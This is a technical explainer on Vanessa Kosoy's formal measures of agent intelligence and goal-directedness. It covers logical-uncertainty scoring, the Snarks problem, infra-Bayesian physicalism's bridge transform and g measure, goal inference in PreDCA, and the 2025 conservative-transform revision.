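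The definition of depth doesn't guarantee that earlier events, such as the unicorns coming into existence, are settled before later ones, such as their installing a program. Kosoy notes that $D$ corresponds to the memory a computation needs, not its running time. All statements receive their truth values at once, so a long chain of reasoning is only as deep as its longest step. A simulation of a billion steps may therefore be no deeper than one of ten steps if each state takes about as much space to write down. The order depends on whether the unicorns' existence takes less memory to establish than the program's absence. That seems likely if a team of engineers produced the program after long deliberation, but less likely if a creature with simple habits installed a string of zeros.

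This approach should handle Ω's box correctly more often. Ω fills the box or leaves it empty based on a forecast of the program, so it will usually be hard to find out what is in the box without first finding out what the program is. Whether unicorns exist, by contrast, doesn't depend on the program. Depth of analysis is thus an imperfect substitute for the causal graph that the intervention measure uses to determine what explains what. If Ω bases its forecast on some simple trait of the robot's builder, analysis may reveal the contents of the box before it reveals the program, and two-boxing then scores higher again.

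The 2013 construction is more vulnerable to this fault because it sets $T^*$ to the time when being told $Q$ gives the largest gain. If being told about the trivial program helps the predictor most before it has detected the unicorns, $T^*$ will fall in that period.

### Do the probabilities settle down?

Commenters on the February post questioned the coin-toss probabilities themselves. $F$ can neither prove nor refute some statements, and it isn't obvious that their probabilities approach any limit as $D$ grows. One commenter, who had designed a similar scheme, argued that they don't. Let $X$ be such a statement, with a probability of 1/2 so far, and let $Y$ be a long statement that has never appeared in a contradiction. The set {$Y$, $Y \to X$, not-$X$} is contradictory. Discarding it removes a quarter of the assignments in which $X$ is false and none of those in which $X$ is true, so the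 probability of $X$ rises to

$$\frac{0.5}{0.5 + 0.375} \approx 0.57.$$

There is always a fresh $Y$, so jumps of this size could go on forever.

Kosoy answered by considering a new symbol $X$ that no axiom mentions. Every consistent assignment with $X$ true has a mirror image with $X$ false, and she expected this symmetry to hold at least approximately at each depth, not just in the limit. I think she is right about this case. The mirror-image set {$Y$, $Y \to$ not-$X$, $X$} has the same number of symbols as the original, so the same depth removes both and the jumps cancel. Symmetry doesn't help with undecidable statements that the axioms do constrain, and Kosoy said she could neither prove nor disprove convergence for them.

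Another commenter offered a scheme that does converge. It goes through the statements in order of length, decides each by a coin toss, and reverses the latest statement involved in any contradiction it finds. Each statement changes only finitely often. Kosoy replied that her measure doesn't need convergence in general, as long as the utility function is computable. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* describes two other schemes. Abram Demski proposed the first in 2012, a coherent assignment of probabilities that a computer can approximate. The second is a later version that samples programs instead of sentences.

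Probabilities can also converge to the wrong limit. Kosoy guessed that if $F$ can prove separately for each number $n$ that $n$ has some property, then the probability that every number has it should approach 1, even if $F$ can't prove the general statement. The commenter with the similar scheme cited a result that Will Sawin had proved at a workshop, which says that if a convergent scheme gives a limit of 1 to every true statement that all numbers have some checkable property, it must give a limit of 0 to some true statements of a more complicated form.

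### Self-trust and the 5-and-10 problem

The same commenter asked whether the formalism helps with self-trust. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system strong enough for arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. An agent that acts only on what it can prove in $F$ therefore has trouble justifying a successor that also relies on $F$. Kosoy agreed that the problem remained. In her measure it becomes the problem of choosing $F$, because a program may be unable to use the full power of the system used to score it. *Logical thermodynamics* attempts to give a theory of uncertain reasoning that allows self-trust. It assigns each assignment of probabilities an "energy", to which long pieces of evidence contribute less than short ones.

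In the 5-and-10 problem, an agent chooses between a $5 note and a $10 note by looking for proofs about what each choice leads to. A false statement implies anything, so if the agent takes the $5, "if I take the $10, I get nothing" is true. Suppose the agent would take the $5 if it found a proof that taking the $5 yields $5 and taking the $10 yields nothing. Then if such a proof exists, its conclusion is true. Löb's theorem says that if a system can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true", it can prove the statement. So the proof exists, and an agent that finds it before any other proof takes the $5.

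One commenter thought that the problem couldn't affect an agent that reasons in a consistent system. This seems wrong, because the argument from Löb's theorem doesn't depend on an inconsistency. Another asked whether stopping the analysis just short of refuting a choice was meant to solve the problem, and whether it might cause new ones. Kosoy replied that it gives the right answer in simple examples. If the rules of the problem say that output 0 leads to utility $u_0$ and output 1 to $u_1$, a short proof connects each output to its utility, while no short proof establishes the output. Each choice then gets its proper value, or a close approximation if $u_0$ or $u_1$ has a long binary expansion.

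Her answer extends to the misleading proof that taking the $10 note yields nothing, provided it is longer than the proof that taking the note yields $10. Suppose the misleading proof appears at depth 300 and the other at depth 50. From depth 300 on, taking the note would yield both $10 and nothing, a contradiction, so the choice becomes impossible. The last usable depth is 299, where the choice is still worth $10. If the misleading proof were shorter, the choice would be worth nothing, so the order of discovery matters here as it does for unicorns.

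### An ideal universe and a real one

In March 2014 Kosoy published a second updateless measure with two universes in it. The program sits in an ideal universe $X$, where the hardware always works as designed and no anvil can damage it. Utility depends on a separate universe, $Y$, which needn't contain the hardware at all. Both follow the universal prior, but only $X$ has to obey the hardware rules $N$. The score is

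$$I(Q) := \mathbf{E}_X\Big[\, \mathbf{E}_Y\big[\, \mathbf{E}_L[\, U(Y) \mid q(X) = Q \,] \,\big] \,\Big|\, N \,\Big],$$

where $\mathbf{E}_L$ is an expectation under logical uncertainty. Nothing passes between the universes. The program matters to $Y$ only because its presence in $X$ has logical implications for what happens in $Y$. For example, $X$ might contain an engineer whose deliberations end in a choice of program, and $Y$ might contain an engineer who reasons in the same way but whose robots sometimes break. Supposing that the deliberation in $X$ ends in $Q$ then implies that robots in $Y$ run $Q$ too.

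This removes the parameter $t$, whose proper value was hard to determine. It also means the prior for the real universe involves no updating, which is closer to the spirit of updateless decision theory. The agent can get credit in universes where it doesn't exist, so counterfactual mugging no longer requires it to exist in both outcomes of the coin toss.

The new version also protects the agent's trust in its own reasoning. Under the February measure, an agent would lose all grounds for that trust if it discovered even a small, very early violation of its hardware model. Kosoy's example is a human brain, modelled at the level of particle physics, that finds out it is in fact a simulation that goes no deeper than molecules. In the March version, the discovery is about $Y$ and leaves the ideal hardware in $X$ intact.

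The drawback is that utility can no longer be defined in terms of $N$. The utility function must assign a value to every possible universe, including those that contain nothing recognisable. For an agent that cares about patterns in a cellular automaton, Kosoy suggests decoding every universe into a grid of cells, applying the original utility function to the cells that obey the automaton's rules, and scoring the others separately.

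She also replaced the coin tosses with a random search for proofs. To find the probability that a digit of $U$ is 1 given $Q$, she draws random bit strings until one encodes a proof that $Q$ implies a 1 or a proof that $Q$ implies a 0. Each extra bit in a proof halves the chance of drawing it. If $Q$ is false, both implications have proofs, but a proof that works by refuting $Q$ will often be long. If the direct proof of a 1 takes 100 bits and the shortest proof of a 0 takes 130, the odds favour the 1 by about a billion to one, ignoring other proofs.

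This doesn't get rid of spurious correlations between logical facts, which now arise from differences in proof length instead of depth of analysis. Suppose the digit of pi is again even and a 100-bit proof leads from the trivial program to unicorns and high utility. If it takes 130 bits to show that the digit is even and utility therefore low, the trivial program gets credit for unicorns that don't exist.

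### Snarks and a machine with a childhood

Kosoy soon found another way for a trivial program to score highest. *Agents with Cartesian childhood and Physicalist adulthood* describes creatures called Snarks, which produce a huge amount of utility when they see a robot with the machine code "000000...". They eat any robot with different code and produce a huge amount of negative utility. A universal prior can give a universe with Snarks almost any weight below 1, and if the weight is high enough, the string of zeros gets the maximum score. The correlation isn't spurious, because the Snarks respond to the program itself. The problem comes from a badly chosen reference machine combined with an environment that reads code.

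To fix this, Kosoy splits the hardware in two. A "child machine" receives the inputs and uses them to write a program into a special memory, but it can't act on the world. When the human operator chooses, the hardware copies this program into an "adult machine", which can act. The measure scores a child program on the assumption that the special memory ends up holding what that program would have written. This doesn't assume that the child program itself is present anywhere, so Snarks have no child code to reward.

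They could still reward the adult's code, and a child that always writes zeros would still do well under a prior that favours Snarks. But that child would no longer necessarily beat every rival, because a child that looks for Snarks and writes zeros only if it finds them can do equally well there and much better elsewhere. Kosoy hoped for a theorem showing that the choice of reference machine matters less under the new measure, but she didn't have one.

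A commenter asked for the calculation for a concrete example, such as a thermostat or a 32-bit adder. Kosoy replied that it would be very complicated because the universal prior is uncomputable and she wasn't sure anyone had found the correct definition of logical probability. She also expected the prior over logical statements to have a bias like the one in the prior over universes, and proposed a "fetus" stage in which the machine would learn mathematics before receiving any inputs.

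### Logical induction and logical counterfactuals

In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published logical induction, a computable method for assigning probabilities to logical statements and improving them over time. It treats each statement as a share that pays $1 if the statement is true, and the share's price is the statement's probability. The prices must prevent any trader with an efficient strategy from making unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. In December 2016, Kosoy suggested that logical inductors would be a natural basis for a score like hers.

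Logical inductors would answer the objection about convergence, because their prices approach a consistent set of probabilities even for statements that can't be proved or refuted. They would also improve on coin tosses. If a pattern holds among the statements already checked, traders who bet on it make money until the prices reflect it, so far-fetched claims needn't stay at even odds until someone refutes them. Logical inductors also come to trust their own future probabilities in a certain sense, which partly provides the self-trust that commenters had asked about.

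They don't settle what to believe on a false supposition. The expected utility of $Q$ depends on ratios of the form

$$P(s \mid Q) = \frac{P(s \text{ and } Q)}{P(Q)}.$$

As the inductor becomes confident that the memory doesn't hold $Q$, both prices on the right approach zero, and their ratio could be almost anything. Traders have little reason to correct the ratio, because a bet conditional on $Q$ never pays out if $Q$ is absent. Stopping the inductor before $Q$'s price gets close to zero requires someone to choose the stopping time. If the inductor hasn't worked out the digit of pi by then, the trivial program can still look like evidence of unicorns.

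Later work on updateless reasoning has therefore looked for a prior over logical facts that an agent can keep instead of continually revising. *Naturalistic Logical Updates* traces the idea to a 2012 post by Vladimir Slepnev and to UDT 1.5, an algorithm that he and Paul Christiano suggested at a workshop in 2013. It proposes a different prior, intended to work well with updateless decision theory and to avoid a paradox that Christiano had found. *Open problem thin logical priors* describes what is still missing, a computable prior that incorporates only a fixed set of logical facts yet gives reasonable answers about what would follow from choices the agent doesn't make. To score programs, such a prior would have to treat a one-boxing program as evidence of a full box without treating a string of zeros as evidence of unicorns.

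## Comparing a program's policy with random policies

Kosoy's updateless measures vary which program is in the robot's memory. Her later measure, $g$, keeps the program in place and varies only its policy. The score depends on the probability that a random policy does at least as well as the program's own. A program that does nothing gets no credit for the unicorns around it, because they would be there under a random policy too.

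The measure is part of infra-Bayesian physicalism, a theory of naturalized induction by Kosoy and Alexander Appel. A program's output is a mathematical fact, so much of the theory's formalism is needed to define carefully what would happen if that fact were different.

### The score in bits

$$g(G \mid U) := -\log_2 \Pr_{\pi \sim \xi}\left[\, U(\lceil G \rceil, \pi) \ge U(\lceil G \rceil, G^*) \,\right]$$

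- $G$ is the program, and $G^*$ is the policy it actually follows.
- $\lceil G \rceil$ is the program's code, which identifies the computations in the universe that belong to the agent.
- $\pi$ is a random policy, and $\xi$ is the distribution we draw it from.
- $U(\lceil G \rceil, \pi)$ is the expected utility if the code runs wherever it normally would, but its outputs follow $\pi$.

Kosoy and Appel use losses instead of utilities, so their inequality points the other way.

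Suppose a robot faces a door with ten on-off switches, and only one combination opens it. If $\xi$ makes every combination equally likely, one policy in 1,024 opens the door, and a program that opens it scores 10 bits. A program that chooses a wrong combination scores 0, because every policy does at least as well. Each extra bit halves the share of random policies that do at least as well as the program.

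### Which computations a universe runs

A hypothesis $\Theta$ in this theory is a joint belief about physics and mathematics. The physical part is a state or history $\phi$ from a set $\Phi$. The mathematical part is a "computational universe" $\gamma$, from a set $\Gamma$, that lists an output for every program of interest. Most computational universes contain wrong outputs. For a program that computes 7 × 9, one might list 63 and another 42. Under one possible hypothesis, a light is on if and only if a certain program outputs 1.

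The belief is a set of probability distributions rather than a single one, and an infra-Bayesian agent judges each policy by the distribution under which that policy does worst. If the agent has no idea how likely a coin is to land heads, for example, a bet that pays 1 on heads and nothing on tails is worth 0, and the agent prefers a guaranteed 0.4. In AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), a podcast interview, Kosoy explains that infra-Bayesianism is meant for cases where one can't assume that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses. An agent inside the universe is always in this position, because it can't hold a full description of something larger than itself.

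(Strictly, the members of the set are "contributions", whose probabilities may add up to less than 1. The set must be closed and convex, and if it includes a contribution, it must also include every smaller one.)

The bridge transform determines which computations the universe runs under a hypothesis of this kind. In *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025), Ogren explains the idea using multiplication. Let $\alpha$ be the set of answer sheets that are compatible with a given physical history. If every sheet in $\alpha$ has 63 for 7 × 9, the universe has run that computation. If one sheet has 16 and another has 42, nothing physical can depend on the answer, so nobody has typed 7 × 9 into a working calculator or laid out 63 objects in a 7 by 9 grid.

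Formally, the bridge transform $\mathrm{Br}(\Theta)$ contains every contribution over triples $(\gamma, \alpha, \phi)$ that meets two conditions:

1. The answer sheet $\gamma$ is always a member of $\alpha$.
2. Take any rule $s$ that replaces answer sheets with other answer sheets. Apply it to $\gamma$, discard the cases where $s(\gamma)$ falls outside $\alpha$, and then ignore $\alpha$. What remains must belong to $\Theta$.

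The second condition means that we can change any answer that the physical history leaves open without contradicting the hypothesis.

Suppose a hypothesis gives a light a 0.9 probability of being on if a program outputs 1, and a 0.3 probability if it outputs 0, but gives no probabilities for the output itself. The two cases overlap by 0.3 for "on" and 0.1 for "off", so up to 0.4 of the probability could come from processes that don't depend on the program. The universe therefore runs the program with a probability of at least 0.6. The probability could be higher, because details too small for the hypothesis to describe might also depend on the program.

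With ordinary probability distributions, the transform is almost useless. If a hypothesis is certain that 2 + 2 is 4, no other answer is compatible with any universe, so every universe counts as running the sum. Asking whether the universe runs a program is meaningful only if the hypothesis leaves the program's output open.

### Keeping the code and changing its outputs

To evaluate a policy $\pi$, Kosoy and Appel keep only the cases in which $G$'s outputs agree with $\pi$, and take the worst expected utility among those. The outputs have to agree with $\pi$ only on histories the agent really experiences, meaning that the universe has run $G$ at every earlier step and that any computer $G$ consults works correctly. Otherwise, the agent would be responsible for copies of itself with false memories, and no agent can learn if it can't trust its memory. Kosoy and Appel regard this part of the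 definition as tentative.

The prior weights of the hypotheses don't depend on $G$. Even so, $g$ makes use of the evidence that a program's existence provides, and a simplified case shows how. Suppose each hypothesis $H$ gives ordinary probabilities once the policy is fixed, and the policy doesn't affect whether the universe runs $G$. Let $w_H$ be the prior weight of $H$ and $p_H$ the probability that its universe runs $G$. Let $u_H(\pi)$ be the expected utility if it does and $v_H$ the expected utility if it doesn't. Then

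$$U(\lceil G \rceil, \pi) = \sum_H w_H \left[\, p_H\, u_H(\pi) + (1 - p_H)\, v_H \,\right]$$

$$U(\lceil G \rceil, \pi) - U(\lceil G \rceil, G^*) = \sum_H w_H\, p_H \left[\, u_H(\pi) - u_H(G^*) \,\right].$$

The products $w_H p_H$ also appear in the conditional measure, so universes likely to contain the program count for more when we compare policies. But anything that would happen under every policy cancels in the brackets, as does everything in universes that don't run $G$. Of the two parts of the selection term described earlier, $g$ excludes the evidence about the world and includes the evidence about the program's usefulness.

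Ogren similarly describes physicalist agents as optimising mainly for the hypotheses in which they have influence. Hypotheses in which the universe runs nearly every computation usually have little effect on the comparison, because almost everything happens whatever policy the agent follows.

In the charger example, the universes that contain the direct program mostly have the charger on the left. Going left earns 0.95 there, searching both sides earns 0.7, and going right earns 0.05, so the program's own policy is the best of the three.

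The planetary defence program also scores well. Its existence is evidence that asteroids threaten the planet, but the asteroids are there whichever policy it follows. If one random policy in a million would protect the planet as effectively, the program scores about 20 bits.

### Unicorns that respond to code or to behaviour

In the original unicorn example, if the robot's outputs don't affect utility, every policy does equally well. The probability in the formula is then 1, so $g$ is 0 no matter how good the unicorn universe is.

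The result changes only slightly if some policies cause damage. Suppose one random policy in ten would make the robot break something, while the others do no worse than doing nothing. Then 90% of random policies do at least as well as the trivial program, so its score is $-\log_2 0.9$, or about 0.15 bits.

Kosoy's Snarks, which reward any robot whose machine code is a string of zeros, don't raise the score either. The code is a string of zeros under every policy, so the Snarks always give the reward. If the program were instead inserted from outside, its score would include the Snarks' reward.

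Suppose instead that the unicorns watch the robot's first ten outputs, each 0 or 1, and produce utility only if all ten are 0. If $\xi$ is uniform, one policy in 1,024 meets this condition, so "always 0" scores 10 bits. The score is the same if the unicorns read the robot's code and simulate it to predict the outputs. The robot and the unicorns run the same computation, so changing the policy also changes the result of the simulation.

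There is good reason to count this kind of dependence. A predictor who fills a box after simulating the program is like the simulating unicorns, so the one-boxing policy earns 0.9 and the two-boxing policy 0.1. If these are the only policies and are equally likely, the one-boxing program scores 1 bit and the two-boxing program scores 0. Ogren accordingly says that physicalist agents follow functional decision theory, in which an agent chooses the output of a computation wherever that computation runs. A rule that excluded rewards for behaviour would also exclude most of what the Legg-Hutter measure tests.

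The unicorns' rewards seem wrong because the program had to do so little to earn them. It would output zeros for anyone, and it hasn't discovered that the unicorns want them. If the prior includes many environments that reward different behaviour, a program that finds out what each one rewards will outrank it. The ranking therefore depends on the prior over hypotheses, and Kosoy and Appel list finding a natural version of Solomonoff's prior for physicalist hypotheses as an open problem.

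The measure $g$ is sensitive to the prior, because small differences in utility can decide how policies rank. Suppose the robot's outputs make no difference under any ordinary hypothesis, but one hypothesis with a weight of $2^{-100}$ contains unicorns that reward ten zeros. That hypothesis would barely change an average of utilities, but under $g$ it breaks the tie between policies and raises the trivial program's score from 0 to 10 bits. One could treat policies as equal when their utilities differ by less than some small margin, but someone would have to choose the margin.

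### Which policies count as random

If $\xi$ makes every sequence of outputs equally likely, $g$ gives high scores to some very dull programs. For example, the robot whose utility function rewards it for never moving its arm might send 1,000 signals to the motor, each 0 or 1. Only one of the $2^{1000}$ possible sequences keeps the arm still, so the program that always sends 0 scores 1,000 bits.

Kosoy and Appel suggest a simplicity prior for $\xi$, under which short policies are common. This gives every program a maximum score. The program's own policy always does at least as well as itself, so

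$$\Pr_{\pi \sim \xi}\left[\, U(\lceil G \rceil, \pi) \ge U(\lceil G \rceil, G^*) \,\right] \ge \xi(G^*)$$

$$g(G \mid U) \le -\log_2 \xi(G^*).$$

If "always 0" has a weight of 1/32, it can never score more than 5 bits. In general, a policy's maximum score is roughly the length of its shortest description.

| Situation | "Always 0" with uniform $\xi$ | "Always 0" with weight 1/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Unicorns install the program, and its outputs don't matter | 0 | 0 |
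| Snarks reward its code | 0 | 0 |
| Unicorns reward ten outputs of 0 | 10 bits | At most 5 bits |
| The goal is 1,000 signals of 0 | 1,000 bits | At most 5 bits |

The limit also reduces the error from a badly chosen prior over universes. Under a dogmatic prior, where every policy except "do nothing" leads to low utility, the trivial program scores only 5 bits, its maximum. However, a capable program that does anything else may score almost 0, so the trivial program still wrongly ranks above it.

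The same limit applies to short but very capable programs. A brute-force search for the best policy might take only a few hundred bits to write down, so its score can't be much higher than a few hundred, however well it performs. Kosoy and Appel expected that there is no highest possible $g$ across all programs, but they hadn't proved it. No program can have an infinite score if $\xi$ gives every computable policy some weight.

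*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) also uses a uniform baseline, but to measure how much better one can predict an agent's behaviour by assuming that it pursues a given utility function than by guessing uniformly. It compares the behaviour with models of agents at every level of competence. If a mouse has two directions to choose from and moves towards the cheese 80% of the time, the improvement is about 0.28 bits per decision. A mouse that reliably avoids the cheese is also predictable, so it gets a positive score too, unless one adds a minus sign for agents that do worse than chance. That mouse's $g$ would be close to 0, because nearly every random policy gets at least as much cheese.

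### What a ranking leaves out

$g$ keeps the order of the policies and discards how far apart they are. In the following made-up example, the program's code stays the same and only its policy varies:

| Expected utility of the program's policy | Share of random policies that do at least as well | $g$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 1/8 | 3 bits |
| 0.90 | 1/16 | 4 bits |
| 0.91 | $2^{-30}$ | 30 bits |

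Going from 0.10 to 0.90 adds 4 bits, and the last hundredth adds 26. The 26 bits may fairly reflect how hard that last step is, but they are a poor measure of how much it is worth.

Different programs also face different ranges of outcomes. In the charger example, the direct program and the searching program each follow the best policy available to them. If the only policies are going left, going right and searching, and all three are equally likely, both programs score $\log_2 3$, or about 1.6 bits. But a programmer would rather install the direct program, because it earns more. So $g$ is better for judging how well a program uses its position than for choosing between programs in different positions.

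*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) measures how much better an agent performs than random actions. The agent scores 0 if it does no better and 1 if it performs as well as its own capabilities allow. A weak agent that does its best can therefore score 1 on a task it often fails. This scale requires first measuring the agent's capabilities, whereas $g$ requires only a distribution over policies.

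The measure $g$ gives fairly sensible scores in the Heating Up game. A program that overheats while searching for the answer destroys the prizes before its output matters, so every policy earns 0 and the program scores 0. The program with the stored answer wins ten prizes, while the other action wins one, so it scores 1 bit if the two actions are equally likely. But a program that stays cool and takes a single prize also scores 0, even though it wins more than the one that overheats.

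### Recognising agents and inferring their goals

Kosoy uses $g$ in PreDCA (Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance), a proposal for an AI that identifies the people who built it, infers from their behaviour what they want, and helps them get it. The bridge transform lists the programs that a universe runs, including the computations in human brains. $g$ then helps to identify which of these programs are agents and what their goals are.

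Given a program $G$, each candidate utility function $U$ gets the weight

$$P(U \mid G) \propto \frac{2^{-K(U)}}{\Pr_{\pi \sim \xi}\left[\, U(\lceil G \rceil, \pi) \ge U(\lceil G \rceil, G^*) \,\right]} = 2^{\,g(G \mid U) - K(U)},$$

where $K(U)$ is the length of the shortest program that computes $U$. A utility function is plausible if the program is unusually good at satisfying it and it doesn't take many bits to describe. The largest value of $g(G \mid U) - K(U)$ indicates how much the program resembles an agent. Kosoy's 2013 method also favoured short utility functions, but relied on a model of the optimiser that produced the person.

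Suppose Alice picks four items in sequence from 16 kinds of fruit and vegetables, with repeats allowed. Four of the kinds are red, and she picks an apple, a pomegranate, a strawberry and a tomato, all red. With $\xi$ uniform, one policy in 65,536 picks exactly this sequence, so Alice scores 16 bits on the goal "pick these four in this order". One policy in 256 picks only red things, so she scores 8 bits on "pick red things". If the first goal takes 22 bits to describe and the second takes 6, subtracting these from the scores gives −6 and 2, so the second goal is 256 times as plausible.

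The method depends heavily on $\xi$. If $\xi$ is uniform, a dead machine that outputs 1,000 zeros has a $g$ of 1,000 bits for the goal "output zeros". If that goal takes 10 bits to describe, the total is 990, which makes the machine look like an extraordinary agent. If $\xi$ is instead a simplicity prior that gives "always 0" a weight of 1/32, $g$ is at most 5 bits and the total is at most −5.

*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) describes a related test that Orseau and colleagues published in 2018. It uses Bayes' rule to compare two explanations of a system's behaviour. The first is that the system is an agent that nearly always takes the best action for some utility function, with less weight on utility functions that take longer to describe. The second is that the system is a device that maps inputs to outputs without any goal. Unlike Kosoy's formula, which measures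 how rare it is to achieve a goal as well as the system does, this test measures how well a goal predicts the system's actions.

PreDCA next looks for precursors, agents that could have prevented the AI from existing. An agent $H$ is a precursor of $G$ if the universe wouldn't run $G$ had $H$ followed some other policy. The person who switched the AI on is a precursor, and a cat that could have chewed through the power cable might be one too. Kosoy proposes narrowing the list to agents that are in close causal contact with the AI and have a $g$ in the human range. The upper limit on $g$ is meant to exclude superintelligent agents that might, under some hypothesis, be simulating the AI to manipulate it.

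The definition of a precursor has a technical gap. If a hypothesis implies with certainty that $H$ creates $G$, supposing otherwise contradicts the hypothesis and leaves nothing to evaluate. Kosoy suggests using vaguer versions of the hypothesis that do not determine whether $H$ creates $G$.

Finally, the AI combines the utility functions of the people it has identified and acts on the result. It infers these functions only from what people did before it started running, so it has nothing to gain by changing what they want.

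Human behaviour may not contain enough information to distinguish between some utility functions. Suppose one utility function counts happiness as a chemical state of the brain, and another excludes happiness that comes from keeping brains in vats. An ordinary person's behaviour might serve both equally well, because ordinary people can't put everyone in a vat. The person's $g$ is then the same for both functions, and if the second takes 20 more bits to describe, the formula makes the first about a million times as plausible.

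Kosoy has called the inference formula her best guess after thinking about it briefly, though she is optimistic that something like it is right. She is more confident in $g$ itself, but accepts that people may disagree over the details. To support the formula, she wants a theorem showing that a sufficiently high $g$ makes the agent's utility function almost unambiguous.

### Why running more computations can never be worse

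The original theory puts a strange restriction on utility functions. The bridge transform shows that a universe runs some computations, but it never rules any out. An agent that plans for the worst case must therefore allow that the universe may also be running the computations it most wants to avoid.

Suppose an agent cares only about two experiences, being in a red room and being in a green room. It has no memory, so the two are separate. The second column below gives the utilities it was meant to have. The third gives the lowest utility in the second column that is still possible once we allow for further experiences:

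| Experiences the universe is known to run | Intended utility | Worst-case utility |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Red room | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Green room | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Both | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The agent was supposed to prefer no experience at all to the green room. It now treats the two as equally bad, because an apparently empty universe might contain a green room somewhere.

Kosoy and Appel call this restriction the monotonicity principle. If the outputs of computations are held fixed, running more computations never lowers utility. Destroying everything is therefore always the worst outcome, and adding a separate world never makes things worse, however miserable that world is. For a selfish agent, death is the worst outcome and extra copies of itself are never harmful. Their version of a selfish utility function counts only the best-off copy.

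This also affects $g$. Suppose a program is very good at preventing a painful computation. The universe might still be running that computation under every policy, so every policy has the same worst-case utility and the program scores 0, like a program that does nothing. The planetary defence program avoids this problem if its goal is to keep valuable computations going.

People can easily imagine worlds worse than nothing, which is awkward for a method meant to infer human goals. Kosoy and Appel thought this was most likely because people aren't perfect physicalists. They also considered that the formalism might be wrong, that aversion to death might depend on beliefs about an afterlife, and that one should simply accept the principle. They argued that an AI with this restriction would usually still do roughly what its user wanted. It would go wrong mainly if it had to choose between destroying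 everything and something even worse, or if it created several disconnected worlds, some of them bad.

### The 2025 revision

In 2025 Ogren presented a version without the restriction and credited Kosoy with the mathematics. This version replaces the original bridge transform, now called "liberal", with a "conservative" one. The conservative transform starts from the same set of contributions but keeps only those that assume as few computations as possible, given the hypothesis. It then adds whatever is needed to make the result a valid set of beliefs, including the variants produced by changing answers that physics does not determine.

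In the earlier example with the light, the liberal transform gives a probability of at least 0.6 that the universe runs the program, while the conservative transform gives exactly 0.6. With the conservative transform, the result can also be that a universe doesn't run a program at all. An agent can then prefer an empty universe to a green room, and a program that prevents painful computations can get a high $g$. Selfish agents with several copies no longer have to care only about the best-off copy.

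The revision gives up a useful property of the original. Ruling out some of a hypothesis's possibilities never adds possibilities to its liberal transform, but it can add them to its conservative transform. Ogren gives an example with two answer sheets and a single physical state. If the hypothesis leaves everything open, its conservative transform implies that physics doesn't depend on the answer. If the hypothesis instead specifies that the first sheet is correct, the transform implies that the universe runs the computation, which the broader hypothesis's transform excluded.

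Kosoy and Appel originally considered a similar change and expected it to interfere with learning. It is still unclear whether it does, because neither version has an adequate theory of learning. Ogren calls this the biggest remaining hole. Above all, both versions lack a regret bound, a proven limit on how much an agent loses by having to learn which hypothesis is true. Some losses can't be limited this way, because a single bad action may do permanent damage before the agent has learned to avoid it. A narrower aim is to show that an agent can learn mathematical facts from its computer if it has plenty of computing power and running programs has negligible side effects.

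Work on infra-Bayesian agents has continued in simpler settings. In a 2026 experiment, an agent that planned for the worst case had lower worst-case regret than standard reinforcement learners when some features of its environment had no known probabilities. It also chose the better option in Newcomb's problem. The experiment did not test the bridge transform or $g$.
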